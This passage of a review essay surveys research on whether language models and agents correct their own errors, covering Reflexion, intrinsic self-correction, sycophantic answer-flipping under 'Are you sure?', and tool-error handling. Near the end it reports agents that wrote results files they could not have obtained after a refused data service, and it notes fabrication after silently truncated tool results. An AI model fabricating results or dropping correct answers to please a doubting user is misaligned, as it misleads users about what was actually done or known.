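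The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. The reflective retries also received the old code, so the written advice may not explain the whole effect. Much of the advantage also came from one model, Claude Sonnet 5, which often labelled its solutions optimal without proving it. If those cases counted as passes, the lead after one retry would shrink from 27 to 8.

Claude Sonnet 5's mistake helps explain why the studies disagree. On one cutting problem, the model made the same unproven claim in all ten fresh attempts, but added the missing check as soon as it had the auditor's explanation. Retrying alone works when failure is partly due to chance, but an agent that fails for the same reason every time needs new information, which the auditor supplied here.

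Some faults need no diagnosis. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested ReAct and Reflexion agents on 20 tasks, such as booking flights and handling customer complaints, while rewording the requests and making some tool calls fail. With the most heavily reworded requests, ReAct succeeded in 90.0% of runs and Reflexion in 86.3%. When tools failed, ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, and Reflexion made more additional calls. Gupta suggests that ReAct's simpler way of retrying suited these faults better, which is plausible for transient failures. But the experiment used an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the gap in success rates was only three runs out of 80. The results give no reason to expect reflection to help with such faults and only weak evidence that it hurts.

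### Whether agents follow their own lessons

When an agent succeeds after writing a reflection, the content of the reflection may not be the reason. In an example from Shinn and colleagues, an agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picks up the mug at desk 1, where the lamp also stands, then walks to desk 2 and tries to use the lamp from there. In its reflection, the agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second attempt, it goes straight to desk 1, again takes the mug first, and switches on the lamp. The order was not the problem, so the agent's diagnosis was wrong, though its note of the lamp's location may have helped.

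Madaan and colleagues found similar cases. They checked 35 successful revisions by hand, and the feedback was partly incorrect in a third of them. Among 35 failures, 33% followed feedback that misidentified where the error was, 61% followed feedback that proposed the wrong fix, and only 6% came from carrying out good feedback badly. Diagnosis was the weak step. *BenchTrace* (2026) now tests it directly, with 1,821 annotated snapshots of failed runs for measuring how well an agent reflects.

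Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether stored lessons influence agents' behaviour by tampering with them, in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. The systems they studied saved experience from earlier tasks, either as full records of successful runs or as short written lessons. Damaging the full records usually made performance much worse, but performance on most tasks hardly changed when the researchers scrambled the lessons, swapped them for irrelevant ones or replaced them with meaningless symbols. The pattern held for several recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro.

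In one system that stored only lessons, removing them reduced success on web tasks, but corrupting them made little difference. Having a block of advice in the context seemed to help, whatever the advice was. If researchers can replace a lesson with gibberish with little effect, the lesson does not meet Shepherd's condition that the plan must help to cause the behaviour.

The result may not fully apply to Reflexion. Zhao and colleagues found that many of the stored lessons were vague, and these lessons came from other tasks. A Reflexion lesson is about the task the agent is about to repeat, and it can include a specific fact, such as where the lamp is. Tampering with that fact in the same way would show whether the agent relies on it.

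Wrong lessons can also accumulate. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, describes a "self-confirmation trap" in which an agent that judges its own runs stores lessons that agree with one another but are false. One proposed remedy is to have one system judge the runs and another write the lessons. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) proposes linking each lesson to the evidence behind it so the agent can check whether the lesson applies to the current task.

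### New routes and unnoticed errors

Reflection loops can sometimes find new ways to reach a goal. Bai and colleagues built a scheduler in which a model reads the history of failures and divides the remaining attempts among different approaches. In one run, an agent had selected the requested shade of foundation make-up but bought the wrong product. With five attempts left, the model assigned three to a different product, two to rechecking the options on the current one, and none to repeating the same purchase. On the next attempt, the agent chose the same shade of another product and succeeded. It kept the step that had worked and replaced the one that had not, as we would expect of a system that understands what each step is for.

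A change of approach after a failure is weaker evidence on its own. In another shopping task from the same study, an agent with no memory of its failure found the right product on its second attempt, while the agent with a written lesson failed six times. Agents can also misapply a fix they have been given. *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026) describes recipe tools whose error messages name a replacement for an unsuitable ingredient. Agents sometimes added the replacement without removing the original, which caused a new error.

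Reflection loops provide much less evidence that agents notice errors, because in most of them a rule, an answer key or an auditor detects the error. The programming version of Reflexion is a partial exception, since the model writes the tests. When those tests miss an error, the system accepts the faulty program and stops. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues attribute Reflexion's scoring below a single attempt by GPT-4 on MBPP to this difference.

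Silent tool failures pose the same problem. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) observe in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* that after a truncated result "there is no error to reflect on". If the shop manager's refunds tool returned only half of March's refunds, a Reflexion agent could subtract them from the sales and report the wrong net figure. The agent would not write a lesson unless its evaluator caught the mistake.

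## Asking a model to check its own answer

Most reflection loops depend on outside information, such as a test result, a search engine or an answer key. In intrinsic self-correction, researchers ask a model to review and revise its own answer without any new outside information. This tests fairly directly whether the model can notice an error without being alerted to it, at least when the error is in its own reasoning.

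### Answer, review, answer again

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023). They used three prompts in one conversation to ask the model a question, tell it to review its answer and find problems, and tell it to improve the answer based on those problems. In a second round, they repeated the review and improvement steps.

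In one problem, Christina has invited 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them will not come. Each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave $18. When it reviewed this answer, it said the mistake was the 0.75 figure, which the problem had supplied. But its new calculation accounted for the absent guests only once and gave the right answer, $24.

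Models made corrections like this less often than they changed right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues used three sets of questions: GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and HotpotQA, which the models answered without access to Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column comes from a separate version of the experiment, in which the harness used the answer key to decide when to stop revising.

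| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Revising with the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

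Llama-2, an open model from Meta, did worse, falling from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K after two reviews. GPT-4-Turbo lost only a point or two. Some of these differences are small, and Huang and colleagues tested every model except GPT-3.5 on samples of only 200 questions, or 100 for HotpotQA.

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time. When it changed an answer, it more often turned a right one into a wrong one than the reverse, for a net loss of about 16 correct answers over the 1,319 problems. The loss was much greater on CommonSenseQA, where accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1%, so a single review turned at least about half of the right answers wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that CommonSenseQA's wrong options often look somewhat relevant, so a model told to find problems can easily switch to one of them.

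### How an answer key raises the score

Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction on these tests. Huang and colleagues traced the gains to the use of correct labels. The harness compared each answer with the answer key and allowed a revision only if the answer was wrong, so revisions could not lower the score. Reflexion's HotpotQA result, for example, depended on this procedure.

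Using an answer key to choose which answers to revise can raise a score even if the revisions are random. Suppose a model answers 1,000 five-option questions and gets 760 right. A program then replaces each of the 240 wrong answers with a random pick from the four remaining options, which corrects 60. For the 180 answers that are still wrong, it picks again from the three untried options, which corrects another 60. The score has risen from 76% to 88%. GPT-3.5 started from almost the same score on CommonSenseQA and reached 89.7% with the answer key. Without the key, a program that randomly changed every answer once would make all 760 right answers wrong and score 6%.

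A weak first prompt can also make revision look better than it is. One Self-Refine task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not make clear that the text had to include all of them. Self-correction raised coverage from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues put the missing instruction in the first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8% of the concepts, and revision lowered this to 75.1%. The original gain came mainly from adding that instruction at the review step.

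### When revising pays

A lower score after revision does not prove that a model cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, separates two rates that the overall score combines. The recovery rate *r* is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and the harm rate *h* is the share of right answers that it spoils. If *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, then:

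change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*

Suppose a model that rechecks its answers corrects 40% of the wrong ones and spoils 3% of the right ones. If it starts at 60% accuracy, revision adds about 14 percentage points. If it starts at 95%, revision lowers its accuracy by almost a point, because so few of its answers are wrong to begin with. An accurate model can therefore get worse by revising, even when it is much more likely to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a right one.

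The recovery and harm rates are more informative about guidance than the net change in score. A system that changed right and wrong answers equally often would not be compensating for anything in Frankfurt's sense, whatever happened to its score. If it had a high recovery rate and a low harm rate, it would be responding to its errors, even if it changed its answers more readily than its accuracy warranted.

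### The wording of the request

Huang and colleagues' second prompt tells the model to find problems, which suggests that there are some. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, argue that this wording caused much of the damage. In their example, GPT-3.5 is asked where to find a snake in tall grass and first chooses "field". Told to find problems, it observes that snakes also live in forests and switches to "tropical forest". Asked neutrally to verify whether the response is the most appropriate one, it keeps "field".

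Their other condition concerns temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token. At higher settings, a model that leans towards keeping its answer will sometimes reject it by chance. Since most first answers are right, these random reversals do more harm than good. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was sensitive to temperature and GPT-4 was not. They attribute the difference to GPT-3.5 tending to give its verdict before its reasons, while GPT-4 reasons first.

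With temperature at zero, they compared Huang and colleagues' prompt with a neutrally worded one for four models on up to six sets of questions. GPT-4's average fell from 89.1% to 80.5% with the original prompt but rose to 89.7% with the neutral one. Llama 3.1's average fell from 73.8% to 62.1% with the original and rose to 74.8% with the neutral one. The neutral prompt raised all four models' averages by between 0.6 and 1.1 points.

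These results show that the largest losses came partly from the instruction. They are weaker evidence that models can self-correct, because the average gains are small. Temperature cannot explain all of the earlier losses, since Huang and colleagues had set it to zero for GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. They had also given those models a prompt saying that the answer might be correct or incorrect, although Liu and colleagues think even that wording introduces bias. A few words irrelevant to the question could determine whether a model abandoned its answer. This is some evidence against control in Shepherd's sense, which requires success to persist when circumstances change.

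A doubting user can have the same effect. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) describes the FlipFlop experiment, in which a model answers a question and a simulated user then challenges the answer. The challenges included "Are you sure?" and a claim that the user's teacher had called the answer wrong. Across ten models and seven tasks, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points. "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by about 8 points. Adding "I don't think so" before it increased the drop to about 23.

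Changing an answer because a teacher disagrees is sometimes reasonable, since a teacher's opinion is some evidence. But "Are you sure?" contains no evidence about the question, and a model that drops a right answer when asked this is responding to the user's apparent doubt. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

The same data also suggest that the models are sensitive to error. All ten changed their wrong answers more often than their right ones. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points, for the reason in Zhang's formula. It had started at 88.4%, so the right answers it changed amounted to about nine points, while changing its wrong answers could have gained at most three or four, even if every change had been a correction.

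### Finding an error and repairing it

To correct an answer, a model has to detect that something is wrong, locate the error, and produce something better. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors and correcting them separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of problem, including sorting words alphabetically, doing arithmetic and tracking objects as people swap them. One problem was to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". The first three steps of the solution are correct, but the fourth leaves out "hypochlorite".

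Tyen and colleagues asked five models to name the first wrong step in a solution, or to say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% correct overall. Asking for a judgement on every step helped the models locate real errors but also produced more false alarms, which lowered accuracy on solutions without errors. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each additional check gives the model another chance to report an error.

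The repair test gave the harness the location of the first error. The harness cut off PaLM 2's solution just before that step, had the model rewrite the step until it differed from the original (with up to eight tries), and let it finish from there. This repaired 18% to 44% of the solutions with wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when restarting from a randomly chosen step. Restarting at a known error also made up to 11% of the right answers wrong.

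Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding the error is the main bottleneck. The experiment supports this, but it tests only a weak form of repair. The model was never told it had made a mistake, and the faulty step was no longer in its context. It continued from the correct steps before the error, while the harness chose where to restart and rejected any repeat of the faulty step. Showing the model its faulty step and asking for a fix would have tested repair in a stronger sense. The error-finding test also differs slightly from self-correction, because GPT-4 was checking PaLM 2's work and models may treat their own errors differently from another writer's.

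Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of research up to May 2024. They found no major work in which prompting alone led to successful self-correction on general tasks under fair conditions. They consider conditions fair if the first answer is the best the model can give with the information available and no answer key guides the revision. Self-correction did work when the model had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, or had been trained on many examples, often more than 100,000.

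The survey also found exceptions where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model that has listed politicians born in New York can check each name by answering a separate question about where that person was born. The check uses no outside information, but the narrower question may bring out a fact that the model failed to use when writing the list. This also answers Huang and colleagues' question of why a model that can correct an answer did not give the correct one in the first place.

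### Training models to check themselves

Since then, developers have trained models to correct themselves. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) started with Gemini 1.5 Flash and had it make two attempts at problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. For the second attempt, they told the model that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any it found. Before training, its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. It changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8% of the problems and wrong answers to right ones on 4.6%.

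Kumar and colleagues tried several ways of training a model to correct itself by showing it many examples of wrong answers followed by right ones, and none worked well. Training on successful corrections alone made the model change even more right answers to wrong ones than before. When the training data also included cases where both attempts were right, the model learned to leave its answers alone, and none changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The errors in the examples also differed from the errors the trained model made. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its new ones.

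Their own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. It has two stages:

1. The model learns to improve its second attempt, while a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. This prevents it from learning to put all its effort into the first answer and then repeat it.
2. The model learns from rewards on both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

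Throughout training, the model practises on its own mistakes. Before training, revising its first answer lowered its accuracy on MATH by 11.2 points. After training, revising raised accuracy by about 4.4 points, an improvement of 15.6 points. In one example, the model has to find the remainder when 192 is divided by 7. It first answers 1, then simplifies the multiplication on its second attempt and correctly gets 3.

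SCoRe uses an answer key only in training. After training, the model has no key when it revises an answer, so it must judge for itself whether anything is wrong. This removes Huang and colleagues' objection, because the harness no longer selects which answers to revise.

Developers soon applied reinforcement learning on a larger scale in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Kamoi and colleagues say that the training of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model released in 2024, taught it to recognise its own mistakes. Such models now do their checking before the user sees any answer. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, gave reasoning models Tyen and colleagues' error-finding test. The table compares the score of OpenAI's o3 on each task with GPT-4's best score from the three prompts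 that Tyen and colleagues tried.

| Task | GPT-4, best prompt (%) | o3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 44.3 | 64.3 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 90.7 | 92.0 |
| Logical deduction | 67.7 | 82.7 |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 44.0 | 91.0 |
| Closing brackets in the right order | 44.3 | 88.7 |

Tyen and colleagues estimated that on most of these tasks, restarting from a suspected error does more good than harm once the error-finder is right about 60 to 70% of the time. On four of the five tasks, o3's accuracy at finding errors is well above that range.

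Von Recum and colleagues also disturbed models' reasoning while it was under way, which is close to the experiment that Frankfurt's account suggests. They took problems that nine open reasoning models could all solve, cut off each model's chain of thought at one of five points, and inserted a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, random characters, or a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued from its own altered reasoning eight times. In most conditions, the models still reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations on nearly all problems. Larger models recovered more reliably, and early disturbances did more damage than late ones.

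Recovery often followed a short expression of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". When the researchers paraphrased a chain of thought without changing its content, these expressions became rarer and accuracy fell. They conclude that doubt is central to recovery, although paraphrasing also changes other features of style. Recovering from noise and false statements sometimes more than doubled the length of the reasoning.

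This is much better evidence of compensation than a model's reply to "find problems", but it has limits. All the problems were within the models' ability, so a model could get past a false statement by solving the problem again from scratch, without identifying what was wrong. The inserted errors were also sudden departures from sound reasoning, and a mistake that fits the model's own reasoning may be harder to detect.

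### Revision by newer models

Two studies from 2026 repeated the basic experiment on newer models, though neither included the strongest models of late 2026. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models at temperature zero and found gains in most cases. The largest were on SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver assigns true or false to each variable so that a whole formula is true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires putting the values into the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it changed none of its right answers to wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%.

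The gains were smaller where checking was harder. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its answer from wrong to right on 10.6% of the questions and from right to wrong on 9.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly worse on multiple-choice reasoning problems after checking its answers. It also did worse at the word game Codenames, where it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, apparently whether or not the clue was good.

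Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with plain retrying, such as taking the most common of several fresh answers. In a test by Huang and colleagues, copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised one another's answers scored 83.0% on GSM8K using nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%. Some of the newer gains may also come from having a second try. On SAT, though, an extra try alone would not explain why the models changed so few right answers to wrong ones.

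Zhang's study of 29 open models had more mixed results. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. Five different instructions all lowered average accuracy on BoolQ, and the neutral one lowered it least, much as Liu and colleagues would predict. Zhang warns that the procedures varied between models and that some records are incomplete. In one run, accuracy stayed the same because the checking step never changed an answer.

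Stronger models' remaining errors may also be harder to correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) attributes this "Accuracy-Correction Paradox" to Li, who found that weaker models repaired a larger share of their own errors. Figures from Stav and colleagues only partly support this. On open-ended reasoning problems, Gemini 3 Pro Preview repaired about 9% of its errors and the weaker DeepSeek V3.1 about 22%, but on multiple-choice problems Gemini repaired 25% and DeepSeek 11%.

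### Whether failure counts against guidance

A defender of the models could reply that these experiments withhold the information any agent needs to correct its errors. Frankfurt's driver can correct the car's course because the driver can see the road. A driver with closed eyes would fail too, but that wouldn't show that the driver never guides the car. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this argument. Suppose two situations leave exactly the same record, but something has gone wrong in only one of them. A person or model that checks only the record must give the same verdict on both, and so must be wrong about one. For example, a reference to a real paper and a reference to an invented one can look equally convincing, and only a search of the literature will tell them apart. On this view, intrinsic self-correction is an unfair test of a tool-using agent,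 which can normally run the program or look up the fact.

The opposing reply is that models could have noticed many of the errors without outside feedback. For example, the text contained everything needed to notice the missing "hypochlorite". Tyen and colleagues had people without special expertise mark the errors for four of their five tasks, and these people agreed almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.979 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Laban and colleagues also cite education research which found that students usually gain marks when they change answers after careful thought. The comparison is imperfect because students choose which answers to reconsider, while the model must review everything, but it does show that reflection without feedback can help. A lack of feedback also cannot explain the spoiled answers, because changing a correct answer whenever someone asks "Are you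 sure?" is a different fault from lacking information.

Each reply is right about a different kind of error. If the shop manager's agent has the correct sales and refunds but subtracts wrongly, its context contains everything it needs to find the mistake, and failing to find it on review counts against its control over that step. If the refunds tool has silently left out half of the refunds, rereading won't reveal the error. The agent would have to make another call, such as a request for the number of refunds that month, so it is fairer to judge it on whether it makes such a check. GSM8K and Tyen and colleagues' puzzles mostly test errors like the faulty subtraction. The models of 2023 did badly on them, but o3's results show that this was not a fixed limit of language models. HotpotQA without Wikipedia is closer to the case of the missing refunds, because a model that has a fact wrong may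 have nothing to check it against, so a low score there is little evidence about guidance.

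## The same error presented in different ways

A model that misses a mistake in its own answer may be unable to recognise it, or may be able to but fail to do so. To find out which, researchers can keep the error fixed and change only who seems to have made it or where it appears in the context. If the model's response depends only on the error, these changes should not affect the response.

### A mistake by the user or by the model

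*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) puts identical errors in two places. In one version, the user's message contains both a question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the user asks only the question, and Tsui writes the wrong answer as the start of the model's own reply and lets the model continue. In Tsui's example, the model tells the user that the answer is 2, but it ends its turn without correcting the same error in its own reply.

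The benchmark has 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 school mathematics solutions in which GPT-4.1 planted a mistake, and 448 solutions with mistakes that language models had really made. Tsui calls the gap between the two versions the blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0 means the source of the error makes no difference, and 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own reply. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models, none of them running as a reasoning model. The table gives results for eight of them on the 448 solutions with real mistakes. The last column shows accuracy when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

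| Model | Error in user's message (% correct) | Error in model's reply (% correct) | Blind spot (%) | Model's reply plus "Wait" (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.9 | 24.6 | 32 | 46.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 71.0 | 45.5 | 36 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.5 | 47.5 | 39 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 61.2 | 15.4 | 75 | 43.8 |
| Phi-4 | 71.4 | 9.2 | 87 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 75.4 | 8.3 | 89 | 52.7 |
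| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.1 | 2.0 | 89 | 19.4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 49.6 | 1.6 | 97 | 27.0 |

A small blind spot is not always a good sign, since Llama 3.3 70B has the smallest in the table partly because it also did badly with the user's errors. Harder problems don't explain the gap, because it also appears on the trivial questions, where Claude Sonnet 4 was right 99.7% of the time when the mistake was the user's and 42.7% when it was in the model's own reply.

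The word "Wait" doesn't indicate what is wrong, yet it reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" helped less. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In five widely used collections of training conversations, the typical example contains none of these words. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 in one collection and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. More than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so they are very unlikely to have taught the model the mathematics it needed.

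Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some did slightly better with errors in their own replies than with errors in the user's message. One Llama 70B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved 91.6% of the school mathematics problems when the error was in its reply and 88.9% when it was in the user's message.

Tsui also produced corrections without changing any text. In Llama 3.1 8B, Tsui measured the average difference between the model's internal activity when the error was in its own reply and when it was in the user's message. Subtracting a multiple of this difference from the model's activity while it read its own error raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 2% to 26%. A random change of the same size had no effect. At a higher strength, the model sometimes wrote the marker for a new turn before correcting the error, as if it were answering a message. Adding "Wait"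 hardly moved the model's activity in this direction, so the word must work in some other way.

Tsui acknowledges that the comparison cannot separate the effect of the role from the effect of the position in the conversation. A model that receives the error from a user starts a fresh reply and can get full marks by solving the problem again and ignoring the user's answer, while a model that continues its own reply has to go on from the error.

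The errors also came from outside the model being tested, so they may not be ones it would make. Tsui therefore collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as a user's. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. In those cases, they were evidently able to correct the mistake. They may have been unable to correct the rest, so the figure of 64.5% does not estimate how often models overlook errors they could have caught.

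### Copying a claim into another role

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, varied the role label more finely. They took a model's reasoning on a problem, inserted a wrong claim such as "5 × 16 = 96" as one of its thoughts, and kept the problems on which the model carried on without correcting it. They then told the model to audit its reasoning and to identify any wrong intermediate result, using the same words in five conditions:

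1. The claim appears only in the model's own thoughts.
2. A user message repeats the claim after the word "Wait".
3. A user message repeats the claim with nothing added.
4. A tool result, labelled as a calculator's, repeats the claim.
5. A block labelled "memory" in a system message repeats the claim.

The wrong claim is byte-for-byte identical in all five conditions. The original always stays in the model's thoughts, so the last four conditions add a second copy. To test whether repetition alone explains the results, Chen and colleagues also put a second copy in the thoughts of Qwen2.5 72B. The model then identified the error in 23.3% of mathematics problems, up only slightly from 16.7%, compared with 70.0% when the second copy was in the memory block.

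The experiment tested nine models in 12 combinations of model and task type, with 30 problems in each. At least one of the added copies produced a significant gain in 10 of the 12 combinations, and the significant gains ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine combinations still had a significant gain after a stricter correction for the number of comparisons. For six of the combinations, the table gives the percentage of responses that identified the wrong claim.

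| Model and task | Own thoughts only | Plain user message | Calculator result | Memory block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 0 | 60 | 3 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ordering puzzles | 0 | 93 | 27 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 17 | 43 | 43 | 70 |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 40 | 90 | 87 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, mathematics | 53 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| gpt-oss-20B (a reasoning model), mathematics | 77 | 93 | 80 | 93 |

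These percentages count a response as a correction only if it named the wrong claim and rejected it, and many responses reached the right answer without doing so. With the claim only in its own thoughts, Llama 3.3 70B never named the error in the mathematics problems but still answered 70% of them correctly. Qwen2.5 72B named it in 17% and answered 77% correctly. None of the added copies significantly changed either model's final accuracy. With the memory block, Llama named the error in 87% of problems and answered 57% correctly. With the calculator result, it named the error in 3% and answered 87% correctly. Differences in final accuracy between groups of 30 may be due to chance, but Chen and colleagues clearly changed how often models reported an error far more than how often they answered correctly despite it.

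A model can guide itself without reporting a correction, just as a driver who drifts can steer back without saying a word. But a right answer does not prove that the model corrected the error, because it may simply have redone the calculation. Nor can we rely on models to recalculate silently. In a separate test with a neutral prompt, Qwen2.5 72B adopted a wrong claim about 83% of the time when the claim appeared in its own thoughts, and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from an outside role. Adding a sentence that told the model to treat the memory block as true raised the second figure to 70%.

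Chen and colleagues conclude that the models lack "addressability", the ability to single out a claim in their own reasoning and reject it. As evidence, they report that general warnings had little effect. When told that its earlier thoughts might contain errors, Qwen2.5 72B worked out the answer again but identified the incorrect claim in only 3% of problems.

The role label may matter less than the paper's title suggests. Putting the copy in plain brackets, with no new role, raised Qwen2.5 72B's rate from 17% to 33%. A system message raised it to 70% when tagged "memory", but only to 30% with a meaningless tag. Much of the gain to 70% therefore depended on the word "memory", and the system role without that word did no better than plain brackets.

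Reasoning models again did better, though not uniformly. DeepSeek-R1 named the error in all 57 trials, including those where the claim was only in its own reasoning. Qwen3 30B, also in reasoning mode, named it in 53% of problems and gained 30 points from the memory block.

### A failed tool call in a different place

A tool error differs from a wrong sum because the model has to choose what to do next. Woo and colleagues ran two controlled studies of that choice, using 13 open models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. The first study had 60 scenarios, which used six read-only tools, such as one that looks up a parcel. Each scenario had three versions, one each with a transient, fixable and permanent error.

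Models usually receive an error as a tool result. Woo and colleagues compared this with a version in which they removed the failed call and its result, and added a note to the end of the user's request that identified the failed call and the error. Neither version included instructions for handling the error. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct next actions, first with the tool result and then with the note.

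| Model | Repeats after a transient error | Corrects a fixable call | Stops after a permanent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0 → 100 | 2 → 95 | 100 → 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37 → 100 | 48 → 100 | 100 → 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 → 100 | 98 → 92 | 2 → 0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 30 → 100 | 13 → 100 | 100 → 93 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 → 95 | 80 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 42 → 97 | 33 → 93 | 100 → 98 |
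| Qwen3 32B | 32 → 92 | 23 → 98 | 100 → 100 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 33 → 100 | 38 → 87 | 100 → 100 |

Testing one kind of error on its own is misleading, as the first figures show. With ordinary tool results, Qwen3 8B stopped after every permanent error, but it almost never repeated or corrected a call when it should have. A system that gave up after every failure would get nearly the same scores. Llama 3.1 8B almost never stopped, even after permanent errors, but it did use the content of fixable errors, since it nearly always supplied the corrected value.

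The second figures are much better evidence that the models matched their response to the error. Given the note, the five models from Qwen3.5 9B down in the table nearly always repeated, corrected or stopped as the error required. They could evidently distinguish the three kinds of error from the text alone. But the two smallest Qwen models stopped less often when they should have, and called again instead. The note also replaced the failed exchange, so its position may not explain the whole change.

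Woo and colleagues then added a sentence of guidance, such as one saying that the failure was temporary and the same call should succeed if repeated. With both the note and the guidance, nearly every score was 98% or higher, apart from Llama's rate of stopping. Woo and colleagues point out that these scores show only that a model can follow advice, because the guidance supplies the diagnosis. Better content can help in other settings too. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026), which Woo and colleagues cite, reports that feedback naming the permitted alternatives raised one model's repairs from 14 to 36 of 50 tasks.

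Llama's failure to stop depended on the structure of the conversation. When the failed exchange was removed and the note was placed at the end of the original request, Llama 3.1 8B stopped in none of 60 cases, even when the note ended with an instruction not to call any tool again. It stopped in 59 of 60 when a new user message followed the failed exchange. Llama 3.3 70B showed the same pattern in the second study. It stopped after 95% of permanent errors when they arrived as ordinary tool results, 2% when the note and guidance replaced the failed exchange, and 100% when the same note and guidance came in a new user message and the failed exchange was kept.

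The new user message also helped in more realistic conditions, though less completely. Woo and colleagues inserted errors at 30 places in real coding sessions, and the message raised the share of correct next actions by 34 percentage points in each of the two models they tested, to 56% and 58%. They also tried it on six small coding tasks in which a data service refused access. With the message, which included advice to tell the user, a coding agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent reported the problem in 67% of runs with Qwen3 8B and 50% with Qwen3 32B. In 33% and 50% of runs, respectively, it wrote a file of results it could not have obtained.

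### Why small models repeat a failed call

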